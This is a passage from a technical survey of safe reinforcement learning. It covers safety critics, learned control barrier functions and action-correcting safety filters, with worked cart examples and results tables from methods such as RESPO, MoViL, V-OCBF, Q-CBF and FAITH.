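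RESPO learns p, an estimate of φ, from observed transitions with the update p(s) = 1 in an unsafe state and p(s) = γp(s′) elsewhere. The discount causes a milder version of the earlier bias. At γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps before a certain violation gets p = 0.37, so reward still has a weight of 63% there. If the learning rate for p is too high, p measures the risk of the current, imperfect policy instead of the safest one. If it is too low, the multiplier may grow very large while p is still adjusting. In the experiments, both settings made the policy overly cautious and reduced its reward.

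RESPO generally earned the most reward among the safety methods that Ganai and colleagues tested, with few violations. On a button-pressing task, RCRL earned slightly more but had over three times as many violations. To find out which change mattered, they replaced RESPO's total cost with the worst violation, and costs became very high. PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward.

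#### Safe actions that lie apart

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) again measures harm by the worst violation but uses a different type of policy. Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle and can pass it on the left or on the right. The safe steering angles form two groups, separated by angles that cause a collision. Most policies choose actions from a bell curve around one average, and a curve wide enough to cover both groups also covers the unsafe angles between them. *Safe Score Matching* uses a diffusion policy, which starts with a random action and refines it over several steps (five in this case), so it can end up in either group.

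The algorithm uses the learned safety critic Q to choose how to train the refinement. If the state looks safe, training adjusts actions with Q at or below 0 to increase expected reward. If the state looks irrecoverable, training adjusts actions to lower Q. To tell which case applies, the algorithm needs the lowest Q over all actions, which it can only approximate when actions are continuous. It samples one action from the policy, adds small random changes to get several more candidate actions, and takes the lowest Q among them. For a given critic, any error makes this estimate too high, so an incomplete search makes the algorithm more cautious. On a quadrotor task, increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 32 eliminated the observed violations, but the quadrotor ended up further from its target.

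Li and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated robots with a speed limit. The table shows averages over five training runs. Cost is the number of steps per episode above the speed limit. The CAL method limits average cost, here to 25.

| Method | Swimmer, reward | Swimmer, cost | HalfCheetah, reward | HalfCheetah, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| RCRL's algorithm | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
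| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| Safe Score Matching | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

The high figures for RCRL's algorithm on HalfCheetah come partly from two of the five runs, which broke the speed limit at almost every step. Safe Score Matching also had violations during training, but its cost peaked within the first 100,000 of one million steps and then stayed low. On a task where a quadrotor has to fly repeatedly close to its altitude limits, Safe Score Matching classified the fewest starting states as safe, and its judgements were correct less often than RESPO's.

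The switch between reward and recovery depends on the critic's accuracy. Li and colleagues show that if the critic's error never exceeds ε, requiring values of at most −ε instead of 0 keeps all irrecoverable states out of the reward branch. They do not establish such a bound, and their experiments used a threshold of 0. Discounting alone can make ε large. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps before the violation gets a value of −0.24 instead of 0.2, an error of 0.44 even if the network fits the discounted value exactly.

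#### One value for reward and safety

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, remove the switch by letting the safety value cap the reward value. With γ close to 1, the joint value of an action is roughly

min{reward now + joint value of the next state, −K·V},

where V is the safety value of the current policy after that action and K is a large scaling factor. Suppose one action promises a reward of 50 with V = −0.2, and another promises 80 with V = 0.1. With K = 1,000 the caps are 200 and −100. The joint values are then 50 and −100, so the policy takes the safe action. With K = 100, the cap on the safe action would be only 20, and the policy would start giving up reward for unnecessary safety margin.

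K therefore has to be large. If rewards are at most 1 per step, γ is 0.99 and every safe policy keeps V at −0.1 or below throughout the safe set, Rao and colleagues' formula gives a minimum K of 1,010. K must increase as V gets closer to 0. The cart has safe states where V is exactly 0, for which no finite K guarantees the best reward. In practice, Rao and colleagues recommend setting K as high as possible without making training numerically unstable.

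Their proof that the policy becomes both safe and optimal covers learners with a separate table entry for each state and action. They acknowledge that the strict guarantee no longer holds with neural networks. Their neural network version, JointSAC, still did well on 11 simulated robot tasks in which a trained adversary disturbed the robot. Its average cost over 1,500 test episodes was at most 0.03 on every task. On ten of the tasks, it also earned more reward than a policy with a separately trained safety filter.

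### Learning from recorded data alone

Offline learning avoids new violations during training by using only a fixed set of recordings, which must already include some violations. But this makes the minimum over actions harder to estimate. The critic's value for an action that never occurs in the recordings is a guess, and taking the minimum tends to select guesses that are too low.

FISOR, an offline method from 2024, applies the discounted safety equation to recorded data, then trains a diffusion policy to imitate recorded actions, with weights that depend on whether the state looks safe. Wang and Zhang's method, MoViL, uses no discount. It learns a sequence of shrinking sets instead of a number for the worst danger. The first set contains every state that is not itself unsafe. Each later set keeps only the states from which some action leads back into the previous set. After k rounds, the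 set contains the states from which the system can stay safe for at least k more steps.

In the example with the unavoidable violation, the first round removes the state one step before the violation, the second removes the state two steps before, and the 34th removes the state 34 steps before. Every training label is 0 or 1, so a distant violation counts as much as a near one. Wang and Zhang prove that the exact sets shrink to the true safe set under mild continuity conditions.

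To apply this to recordings, MoViL labels a transition 1 if it caused no violation and ended in the previous set. A network then predicts what share of transitions from each state would be labelled 1 under the recorded behaviour, and the algorithm removes states whose predicted share is below a threshold. A later round can remove a state that was wrongly kept, but a wrongly removed state is never restored, and states that depend on it for a safe continuation may then be removed too. MoViL therefore protects any recorded state that was followed by k safe steps.

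The threshold has to suit both the recorded data and the network's accuracy. Suppose that in every state of some safe region, at least 10% of the recorded actions keep the system in that region, and that the network's predictions are off by at most 3 percentage points. Wang and Zhang prove that for systems without randomness, any threshold above 3% and up to 7% then retains the whole region and admits no irrecoverable state in the limit. If only 5% of the recorded actions kept the system in the region, as with a cart whose drivers hardly ever braked, no threshold would meet the condition for this guarantee.

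At deployment, a policy that imitates the better recordings proposes actions, and a second network trained on the final sets checks them. MoViL met the limit on average cost on all 17 robot-control and driving tasks and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared.

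## Learning a barrier function from data

A barrier function b requires only a comparison between one state and the next, unlike a safety value, which predicts the worst danger over the whole future.

### The barrier condition

A barrier function must be negative in every unsafe state. Wherever b(s) is at least 0, some action must also lead to a next state s′ with

b(s′) ≥ (1 − α)b(s).

Here α (0 < α ≤ 1) is the largest fraction of the current margin b(s) that one step may use up.

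If b(s) ≥ 0, then (1 − α)b(s) ≥ 0, so the condition b(s′) ≥ (1 − α)b(s) gives b(s′) ≥ 0. The same argument applies at every step, so a system that starts in a state with b ≥ 0 stays in such states, none of which is unsafe.

For the cart, the obvious candidate, b = −h = 1 − |p|, fails because it classifies irrecoverable states as safe, and from some of them no action can meet the condition. For example, at p = 0.98 and v = 0.8, b is 0.02. After 0.05 time units of full braking, the cart is at p = 1.019, where b = −0.019, which violates the condition for every choice of α.

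A better candidate is b = 1 − max(|p|, |q|), where q is again the point where full braking stops the cart. At p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, it gives b = 0.18.

| Action for 0.05 time units | Next b | α = 0.1 (needs 0.162) | α = 0.5 (needs 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 0.180 | allowed | allowed |
| Coasting | 0.140 | refused | allowed |
| Full acceleration | 0.098 | refused | allowed |

With α = 0.1, the cart has to brake at about 54% of full strength or harder, although it could accelerate for one more step and still stop in time. A small α makes the cart start braking early and gently. With α = 1, the cart may do anything until it reaches the edge of the set, and the proof holds for both values.

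A valid barrier may cover only part of the safe set. For example, b = −1 everywhere meets both requirements but certifies no states as safe, so the size of the certified set matters as well as the barrier's validity.

### Where a dynamics model enters

Checking the condition requires the next state, so a dynamics model is normally needed both during training and at run time. During training, the algorithm has to determine whether at least one action, recorded or not, would meet the condition. At run time, the controller needs the model to compare candidate actions, as it does with V.

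*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned model both in training and at run time. Luo and Ma's CRABS also trains its barrier on a learned model. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) trains without a model but uses a learned one at run time. The state-action barrier from He and colleagues and the Q-CBF need no model at either stage, because they score actions directly. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train the Q-CBF against an adversary in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*.

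### When a safety value is also a barrier

All three methods build on the fact that if V is an exact safety value, b = −V is a barrier. The safety Bellman equation implies that V(s) is at least V(s′) under the safest action, so b(s′) ≥ b(s). When b(s) is at least 0, this gives b(s′) ≥ (1 − α)b(s) for every permitted α. V is also at least h, so b is negative in every unsafe state. The second candidate for the cart was this barrier, and it covers the entire safe set. Oh and colleagues prove the same result for systems with bounded disturbances.

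Discounting can cause the condition to fail. In the earlier example of an unavoidable violation, with γ = 0.9, the discounted value rises from −0.041 four steps before the violation to 0.010 three steps before, so the supposed barrier falls from 0.041 to −0.010. This drop violates the condition for every α.

The condition can also fail in a safe system. Suppose h is −0.5 until it inevitably changes to −0.1 and stays there. The true b is 0.1 throughout. With γ = 0.9, the discounted b is 0.176 two steps before the change, 0.140 one step before and 0.100 afterwards. Each drop is more than 20%, so with α = 0.1 a controller would find no acceptable action. With γ = 0.99, the drops are below 4% and the condition holds here, but it still fails in the case of the unavoidable violation, only earlier.

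Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) study this conflict in continuous time in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*. In this setting, the barrier condition limits how fast b may fall. The usual discounted value function is bounded and continuous, and it is the only solution of its equation, but that equation does not match the barrier condition. An earlier value function that incorporates the condition can be unbounded or discontinuous. Their version works forwards from a chosen set of starting states instead of backwards from failures, and has all the desired properties except smoothness. The barrier condition can fail where the function has kinks, so they train a network to find a smooth barrier around a slightly larger set.

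### A value that counts safe steps

An ordinary discounted sum of rewards can also serve as a barrier function if the reward is designed for it. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) give the learner a reward of 1 for every step that does not end in an unsafe state, and stop the episode at the first violation. At γ = 0.99, a state from which the best policy stays safe forever has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. A state from which a violation is unavoidable within k steps has a value of at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), or about 9.6 for k = 10.

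If every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps, there is a gap between the values of safe and irrecoverable states. Let U be the best achievable value from a state. For H = 10, b = U − R is a barrier for any threshold R above 9.6 and up to 100. Discounting does no harm here because all safe states have a value of 100 and all irrecoverable states have values far below that. However, the gap narrows as H grows. For H = 500, irrecoverable states can have values up to 99.3, which a network would have to distinguish from 100.

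Tan and colleagues extend the proof to learned values whose error never exceeds ε. For H = 10, the theorem can apply with any error below about 45, nearly half the range, but errors that large require an α close to 1. The experiments used R = 50 and α = 0.1, and with those settings the theorem applies only if the error is at most 2.6 in every state.

These experiments used CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole and fails if the pole tilts by 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre. Tan and colleagues sampled states to measure validity, the share of states where the barrier requirements hold, and coverage, the share where b is at least 0. A standard network scored 493 out of 500 at balancing the pole, but its barrier was valid in only 48% of states. Restricting the network's output to the possible range of values raised validity to 75% but lowered coverage from 77% to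 48%. Validity rose to nearly 100% when they also trained the network to output 0 in sampled unsafe states.

Even this best version did not keep all 100 test episodes safe when it corrected a policy that acted at random. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the validity score, which is computed from samples and so gives only statistical evidence.

They also trained barriers on existing recordings of three simulated walking robots. For two of the three, recordings of random behaviour gave better results than expert recordings or mixtures. The barriers again had to correct a random policy, and expert recordings contain few of the clumsy actions such a policy takes.

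### Scoring actions directly

A state-action barrier gives each action a in state s a score Q(s, a), which is at most 0 if the action is acceptable. The barrier comes with a set of safe states. In each of these states, at least one action must be acceptable, and every acceptable action must lead to a state in the set.

He and colleagues offer two main ways to learn the scores. The first applies reinforcement learning to the undiscounted safety equation. For each recorded transition, the loss is

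[max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)} − Q(s, a)]² + ρQ(s, a).

The first term makes the scores consistent from one step to the next. The second, with a small weight ρ, pushes the scores towards the equation's lowest solution, which has the largest safe set. He and colleagues prove that any exact solution is a valid state-action barrier if it is at most 0 somewhere, so converging to a higher exact solution would make the controller too cautious but still safe. An approximate solution may be unsafe. Undiscounted updates do not shrink errors, so He and colleagues claim no guarantee for this version. This version is in effect a safety critic with a threshold of 0, because it has no α to limit how quickly the margin may shrink.

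The second way requires an expert controller, such as an emergency braking routine, that is safe from some set of starting states. It doesn't require the equations of motion or even the boundary of that set. The algorithm learns the scores and a helper function q(s) together, training them to satisfy two inequalities, with β below 1.

Q(s, expert's action) ≤ βq(s)

q(s′) ≤ Q(s, a)

If q(s) is at most 0, the first inequality implies that the expert's action is acceptable, and the second that any acceptable action leads to a state where q is again at most 0. The algorithm can check both inequalities on recorded transitions, and it makes q as low as it can so that the set of states where q is at most 0 is large.

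If the inequalities hold everywhere to within ε, an engineer can restore the guarantee by adding a margin of 2ε/(1 − β) to the danger signal and slightly relaxing the limit on the scores. In the experiment, β was 0.1 and the measured ε was 0.083, so the required margin was 0.18. With β = 0.9, it would have been 1.66, more than half the distance from the centre of the test area to its edge.

He and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to reach a target among four obstacles. For the main comparison they used the reinforcement learning version, which has no guarantee but had learned a larger safe set. They trained it on a million random transitions and used it to correct four controllers. As a baseline, they corrected the same controllers with an ordinary barrier and a learned dynamics model. The table shows the percentage of 141 test runs without a violation.

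| Controller | Uncorrected | Barrier with learned model | State-action barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed, ignores obstacles | 58.2 | 79.4 | 100 |
| Hand-designed, avoids obstacles | 81.6 | 80.9 | 100 |
| Learned, no penalty for violations | 70.9 | 79.4 | 96.5 |
| Learned, with penalty | 82.3 | 89.4 | 100 |

Every run started inside both learned safe sets, so exact barriers would have scored 100% throughout. He and colleagues suggest that errors in the dynamics model and in the ordinary barrier compounded each other. The ordinary barrier's 20-step horizon is unlikely to explain the gap, because the car can brake from top speed in four steps. The state-action barrier must be learned over every combination of state and action, which takes more data. Random transitions collected on a real car would also include collisions.

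### Training against an adversary

A barrier that is valid in calm conditions can fail when something pushes the system. The Q-CBF therefore includes the disturbance d, such as a shove, as a third input to the safety critic. V(s) is now the worst danger under the safest policy when an adversary picks the disturbance after seeing each action. An action is acceptable if

max over d of Q(s, a, d) ≤ (1 − α)V(s).

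If V(s) = −0.2 and α = 0.1, the action must keep the predicted danger at or below −0.18 whatever the adversary does. This requirement is the barrier condition with the signs reversed, and checking it doesn't need equations for the system or the disturbance.

Oh and colleagues train three networks together in a simulator: a critic, a controller that tries to lower its value, and an adversary that tries to raise it. The critic's loss is the square of the difference between Q(s, a, d) and

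(1 − γ)h(s′) + γ max{h(s′), Q(s′, a′, d′)},

where the controller supplies a′ and the adversary d′. This target is discounted, while the proof that V is a barrier concerns the undiscounted value. Even a perfect fit could therefore break the condition.

Finding the worst disturbance for every candidate action would be too slow at run time. Oh and colleagues instead train a second adversary against many different controllers and use the disturbance it outputs. They prove that if this adversary is the best among similar disturbance policies, an action that passes the test against it is also acceptable under the others. A very different disturbance policy could still be worse.

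The experiment used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. An adversary could push its body with up to 50 newtons at any point and in any direction, and a run failed if a corner of the body came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Without correction, the robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 runs. A filter that switched to a backup policy only at the last moment raised this to 38%, and the Q-CBF raised it to 100%. The switching filter left no room for errors in the learned value, and its frequent interventions kept the robot from walking forward. The Q-CBF made smaller corrections earlier. With no failures in 50 runs, a true failure rate of up to about 6% remains plausible.

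### A barrier from recordings

V-OCBF learns from recordings alone. Its update is the discounted safety equation with the signs reversed, and the target for a recorded transition from s to s′ is

y = (1 − γ)(−h(s)) + γ min{−h(s), b(s′)}.

Fitting the average of these targets would again make safe states that drivers handled badly look dangerous. Tayal and colleagues instead use an expectile loss, which weights the squared error by τ when the target is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. At τ = 0.9, the loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates.

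Suppose that drivers in the same state braked half the time, which gave a target of 0.2, and accelerated the other half, which gave −0.1. The average target is 0.05, but the estimate at τ = 0.9 is 0.17. This is close to the target for braking, the better action, and computing it doesn't require evaluating any action that isn't in the recordings.

At run time, the controller looks for the action closest to the task policy's proposal that meets the barrier condition. It uses a learned dynamics model in which an action's effect on the state's rate of change is proportional to the action. If no permitted action meets the condition, the controller relaxes the condition as little as possible, so it can always act, but the action may then be unsafe.

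A model error at run time affects one decision, but an error during training can spread from state to state through the targets. Tayal and colleagues compared the two on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle. They trained on 1,500 recordings of random steering.

| Barrier trained on | Model at run time | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| recordings | true equations | 99.5% |
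| recordings | learned | 98.3% |
| a learned model | learned | 94.6% |

FISOR, the offline method with a diffusion policy, kept 95.8% of episodes safe on the same task. Tripling the run-time model's prediction error lowered the share of safe episodes only from 98.3% to 96.3%.

The best τ depends on how random the system is, because a τ close to 1 bases the estimate almost entirely on the best outcomes, and an action that was safe only by luck can then be rated as safe. For the vehicle, whose motion has no randomness, safety improved steadily up to τ = 0.99. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a speed limit, τ = 0.5 gave a reward of 97 and τ = 0.9 gave 770, both with no violations. At τ = 0.99 the reward fell to 527 and violations appeared, with an average cost of 0.27.

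Tayal and colleagues prove that an exact barrier with exact dynamics keeps the system safe one step at a time. But V-OCBF is trained on a discounted target, so the proof does not cover the barrier it learns, and the Q-CBF has the same problem. They describe V-OCBF's safety as empirical and do not present the learned barrier as a verified certificate.

### Sampled states and all states

The main weakness of a learned barrier is that training enforces the condition only on sampled states, but the proof requires it to hold in every state of the set. If the condition fails in one state in 1,000, a system that visits 1,000 states drawn at random has a 63% chance of meeting at least one state where it fails. In practice, the visited states are not random, and a policy trained to maximize reward may repeatedly drive the system to the edge of the set, where even a small error can push it outside.

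He and colleagues use a statistical bound to extend their measured ε from the training samples to the whole set. Such a bound can show that larger errors are rare among randomly drawn states, but it cannot rule them out.

A proof for all states needs a limit on how much the system's behaviour can change between neighbouring samples. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) learns a barrier from one-step transitions by assuming Lipschitz continuity, which means that the distance between the next states of two nearby states is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states themselves. The barrier is a network made of flat pieces, so the algorithm can enforce the barrier condition between samples too. But setting the limit requires knowledge of the dynamics, and He and colleagues doubt that anyone can obtain a tight one for an unknown system.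 Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that even when the equations are available, the difficulty of formally checking a trained network limits its size.

A plain safety value doesn't have to be as accurate as a barrier function with a small α. Only its sign has to be right to separate safe from unsafe actions, so errors deep inside the safe set do no harm. The barrier must also change at the right rate throughout the set, or the controller will brake unnecessarily or find no acceptable action.

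The extra demand is justified when late, abrupt corrections are dangerous, as they were for the four-legged robot. A barrier is also the better choice when an engineer has a trusted expert controller and can accept a smaller safe set, because the inequalities for q provide a condition to test. If the aim is only to warn of danger, or to use as much of the safe set as possible, a safety value is simpler and can fail in fewer ways.

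## Correcting actions with a learned safety value

A safety filter uses the safety critic's scores to decide which actions the system executes. Before every step, the task policy, which is optimized for reward, proposes an action a, and the critic gives it a score Q(s, a). If the score is at most 0, the system executes the action. Otherwise, the filter replaces it. The task policy doesn't have to account for safety, so an engineer can swap it for another and keep the same filter.

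*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most filters follow this keep-or-replace logic. Sue and colleagues use the simplest replacement, the action that their critic rates safest. Because learned values are only approximate, they accept a proposal only if Q(s, a) is below −δ, where δ is a margin that the engineer tunes.

### Switching or correcting

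Suppose the cart is at p = 0.66 with v = 0.8, so full braking would stop it at p = 0.98. Each action lasts 0.05 time units, and the task policy proposes full acceleration. The filter can either switch to a backup policy, which brakes fully, or make the smallest correction that keeps the cart safe.

| Response | Executed action | Stopping point afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 | 1.06 |
| Switch to the backup policy | −1 | 0.98 |
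| Smallest correction | −0.49 | 1.00 |

Switching only requires the critic to get the sign of Q right for the proposed action, but the resulting motion can be jerky. If the task policy keeps proposing full acceleration, the filter brakes for 13 steps until v is 0.15, allows one step of acceleration, and then brakes again. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this chattering as a known problem with task policies that don't account for the filter.

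The smallest correction preserves more of the proposed action, but the filter has to search all possible actions for the point where Q crosses 0. This correction also leaves the cart with no margin, so only full braking is safe at the next step. A barrier condition with a small α avoids this by making the cart start braking earlier.

Engineers with equations of motion usually find the smallest correction by solving an optimization problem at every step. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, use a formula instead. In its simplest form, such a formula treats the critic as a straight line around the proposal and executes

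a − g · Q(s, a)/‖g‖²,

where g is the rate at which Q changes with each component of the action. On the cart, this gives −0.43 instead of −0.49. The stopping point is then 1.003, just past the limit, because the true Q is slightly curved. A small margin δ would cover the error.

Making the smallest correction at each step does not minimize the total effort. If the effort of each correction is the square of its size, one correction of size 2 takes 4 units of effort, while two of size 1 take only 2 in total. Correcting a proposed action that is still safe can therefore reduce the total. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the future effort that an action will cause. In simulations of a drone flying around two obstacles, the filter roughly halved the average total effort over 100 starting conditions.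 The filter still strictly enforces the barrier condition, so a poor estimate wastes effort but does not make the drone unsafe. However, the method requires the equations of motion.

### How FAITH learns the correction

FAITH, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, trains a network to output the correction directly. It needs neither equations nor a search at run time.

The safety critic uses the discounted safety update to learn Q from recorded transitions. That update requires the lowest Q over all next actions, which is hard to find for a robot with 29 joints. A second network, the backup actor, therefore learns to output the action with the lowest Q, and the critic uses this action in its target.

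The filter network receives the state and the proposal a, and outputs an executed action a′. Training minimizes

‖a′ − a‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a′) + δ).

The first term keeps the correction small. The second penalizes actions that the critic rates as unsafe, and its weight λ grows during training. In the cart example with δ = 0, the best a′ at λ = 50 is −0.03, so the cart would barely slow down and later pass the limit. Once λ exceeds about 75, the best a′ is −0.49, the smallest safe correction. Zhang and colleagues found a similar threshold in their tests on the cart. The share of episodes from recoverable starts that were safe rose from 0.01% with a quarter of their usual maximum λ to 99.99% with half of it.

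A filter that can output only safe actions has no output in an irrecoverable state, where no action is safe. FAITH's loss still has a minimum there. Every action incurs the penalty, so a large λ favors the action with the lowest predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues prove that the a′ that minimizes the loss has a Q at most D²/λ above the lowest possible Q, where D is the largest distance between two permitted actions. For the cart, D is 2, so λ = 100 gives a gap of at most 0.04. The proof applies to the exact minimum of the loss, which a trained network only approximates.

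The task policy is trained with PPO on episodes in which the filter corrects its proposed actions. Its objective contains only the task reward, so there is no penalty weight or Lagrange multiplier to balance. The policy learns to work with the filter because each proposed action is credited with the reward from the corrected action. The critic, backup actor and filter train on a large store of past transitions, which keeps old violations available after the policy has stopped causing new ones. The backup actor also controls some of the training episodes so that the data include its actions.

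### Results on the cart

Zhang and colleagues gave the cart a reward that peaks one unit beyond each wall, so a policy that ignored safety would always leave the track. They drew starting positions and speeds uniformly from between −1 and 1, which makes the best possible result easy to calculate.

For a speed v above 0, positions between 1 − v²/2 and 1 are irrecoverable, a stretch of length v²/2. Integrating over v from 0 to 1 gives an area of 1/6. Leftward motion adds another 1/6, for a total of 1/3. The whole range of starts has an area of 4, so the irrecoverable share is one twelfth, as mentioned earlier.

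Full braking from an irrecoverable start overshoots the wall by p + v²/2 − 1. At a given speed, this overshoot is spread evenly between 0 and v²/2. Its integral over position is v⁴/8, and integrating this result over v gives 1/40. Dividing by the area of the irrecoverable region, 1/6, gives a mean unavoidable overshoot of 6/40 = 0.15.

The learned filter matched this limit, with the same mean overshoot in the test as the exact controller (0.1499). All its episodes from recoverable starts were safe, and its return was within 1% of the exact controller's. These figures describe the system after training. The paper does not count the violations in simulation that the critic learned from.

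Without the backup actor's data, the share of safe episodes dropped to about 84%, averaged over three training runs with a standard deviation of 27.92 points. Two perfect runs and one with about 52% safe episodes would produce nearly the same figures. The missing data may therefore have harmed only one run, in which case an engineer who trained only once could easily have missed the problem.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the filter network with a numerical search that drew 1,025 actions at random and chose the acceptable one closest to the proposed action. On the cart, the search was as safe as the network but 18 times slower. On a Safety Gym task in which a car drives in circles between walls, the search kept 96.9% of episodes safe, compared with 100% for the network.

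### A humanoid near people

The larger test used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints. The robot had to follow walking commands while keeping its whole body out of regions that represented people. A fall counted as safe if the robot stayed outside those regions. In a harder version, each episode began with a push to the robot.

Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with a hand-designed barrier that corrects the robot's walking speed and treats its body as a moving disc. A higher gain lets the robot approach a region faster.

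| Method | Safe, walking | Return, walking | Safe, pushed | Return, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
| Barrier, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

On the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return, and about 2 of 4,096 episodes were unsafe. The barrier with a gain of 1 earned nearly the same return, with about 12 unsafe episodes. FAITH's advantage on this task is small, but FAITH does not require a hand-designed barrier.

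With FAITH, the robot stayed safe in 85.45% of episodes when pushed. This was less than one percentage point better than with the best barrier, a difference that could be due to chance. But unlike with the barrier, the robot responded to a hard push by giving up its balance and falling away from the protected region, which explains FAITH's low return. In episodes where every method failed, the robot's body entered the region about 40% less deeply with FAITH than without a filter. The safe set for this robot is unknown, so nobody can say how many of the remaining failures were avoidable.

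The researchers also pushed a physical G1 standing near a stack of boxes. It recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. They present these trials as demonstrations and report no statistics on safety or harm. They state that the controller has no formal guarantee because of discounting, a finite λ and learning errors, and that their danger signal does not account for how severe an impact would be.

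### Why a perfect filter costs no performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not limit what a policy can achieve, though engineers often assume that filters do. They call a filter perfect if, in every state of the safe set, it outputs only actions that are certain to keep the system in that set, and leaves every such action unchanged when the task policy proposes it.

Let F(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a. The best achievable value U under the filter satisfies

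U(s) = max over all a of [r(s, F(s, a)) + γ · average of U(s′)].

For the best safe policy, the corresponding equation takes the maximum over safe actions only. A perfect filter passes every safe action through unchanged and never outputs an unsafe one, so both maxima range over the same executed actions. The two equations are therefore identical, and for γ below 1 they have only one solution. So a policy that is optimal under the filter earns as much as the best safe policy, provided the same filter remains in place during use.

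The proof does not depend on which safe action replaces an unsafe one. On the cart, the best return would be the same whether the filter switched to full braking or made the smallest correction. A filter that also blocks safe actions is still safe, but it may exclude the most rewarding safe behavior. With α = 0.1, the barrier in the earlier example prevents the cart from coasting at p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, although the cart could still stop in time.

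The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe set and that the learning algorithm converges. It gives no information about how long convergence takes.

A learned filter can fall short of a perfect one in two ways: its critic can accept an unsafe action, which breaks the safety guarantee, or refuse a safe one, which may reduce the policy's reward. Discounting alone can make the critic accept unsafe actions, and approximation errors can cause both mistakes. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to an ideal version of FAITH and say that the theorem does not cover the controller they deployed.

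Oh and colleagues compared two filters while training a simulated car on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The first relied on the learned safety value and had fewer violations than CPO or an unconstrained learner, but did not eliminate them. The second simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car came to a stop safely. It had no violations in five training runs on each task, and its final return matched or exceeded that of the other methods. However, it needs a dynamics model at run time, which here was the simulator.

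The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. It excludes the violations that occurred while the backup policy and safety value were trained, which had already taken two million steps.

### Action aliasing and where to put the filter

A perfect filter preserves the best policy but can make it harder to find. In the cart example, the smallest correction turns every proposal between −0.49 and 1 into −0.49. Suppose −0.8 would earn the most reward and the policy proposes 0.5. Proposing 0.4 or 0.6 instead would have the same result, so the learner gets no information about which direction to change its proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. When actions have several components, the learner loses only the information about moving the proposal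 straight towards or away from the safe actions.

The filter's effect depends on where the engineer places it during training. If it is part of the environment, the reward critic scores the proposed action, and the learner treats the correction as part of the environment's response. If it is part of the policy, the reward critic scores the executed action, and the learner calculates how changing the proposed action would change the executed one.

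Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the correction is placed inside the policy or in the environment. For A2C, an algorithm that samples its actions at random and learns only state values, the two placements also produce identical updates. The choice matters for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action for each state. If the correction is inside the policy, aliasing makes part of each policy update exactly zero. If it is in the environment, a perfect reward critic would also make that part zero, but an imperfect one often retains some slope that the policy can follow.

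In tests with TD3 on four tasks, placing the filter in the environment gave clearly better results than placing it inside the policy on three: balancing a drone, managing a building's energy use, and steering around obstacles. Several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged. On the fourth task, a pendulum, the two placements gave similar results.

The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. A proposal of 0.5 is then penalized more than one of 0.4, which restores the missing direction for improvement. In principle, the best return is unchanged, since a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs the penalty, but large penalty weights sharply reduced performance on the pendulum. When the filter is inside the policy, the equivalent remedy is a separate critic that predicts future penalties. With a suitable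 remedy, placing the filter inside the policy matched or beat the other placement, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

Placing the filter in the environment is therefore the sensible default, and FAITH does this. Adding the filter only after training is worse because the policy never learns to deal with the corrections. When Zhang and colleagues stopped training the task policy through the filter, its return on the car task fell from 19.2 to 9.0. Ju and colleagues also train with the filter in place and add a loss that teaches the policy to need fewer corrections.

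### Filtering language-model agents

A filter can score text as well as joint angles or the Jenga robot's camera images. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to agents built on large language models. Most safeguards for such agents block outputs they classify as harmful. Pandya and colleagues argue that blocking is not always safe, because an agent that refuses to steer a fast car towards safety will crash it.

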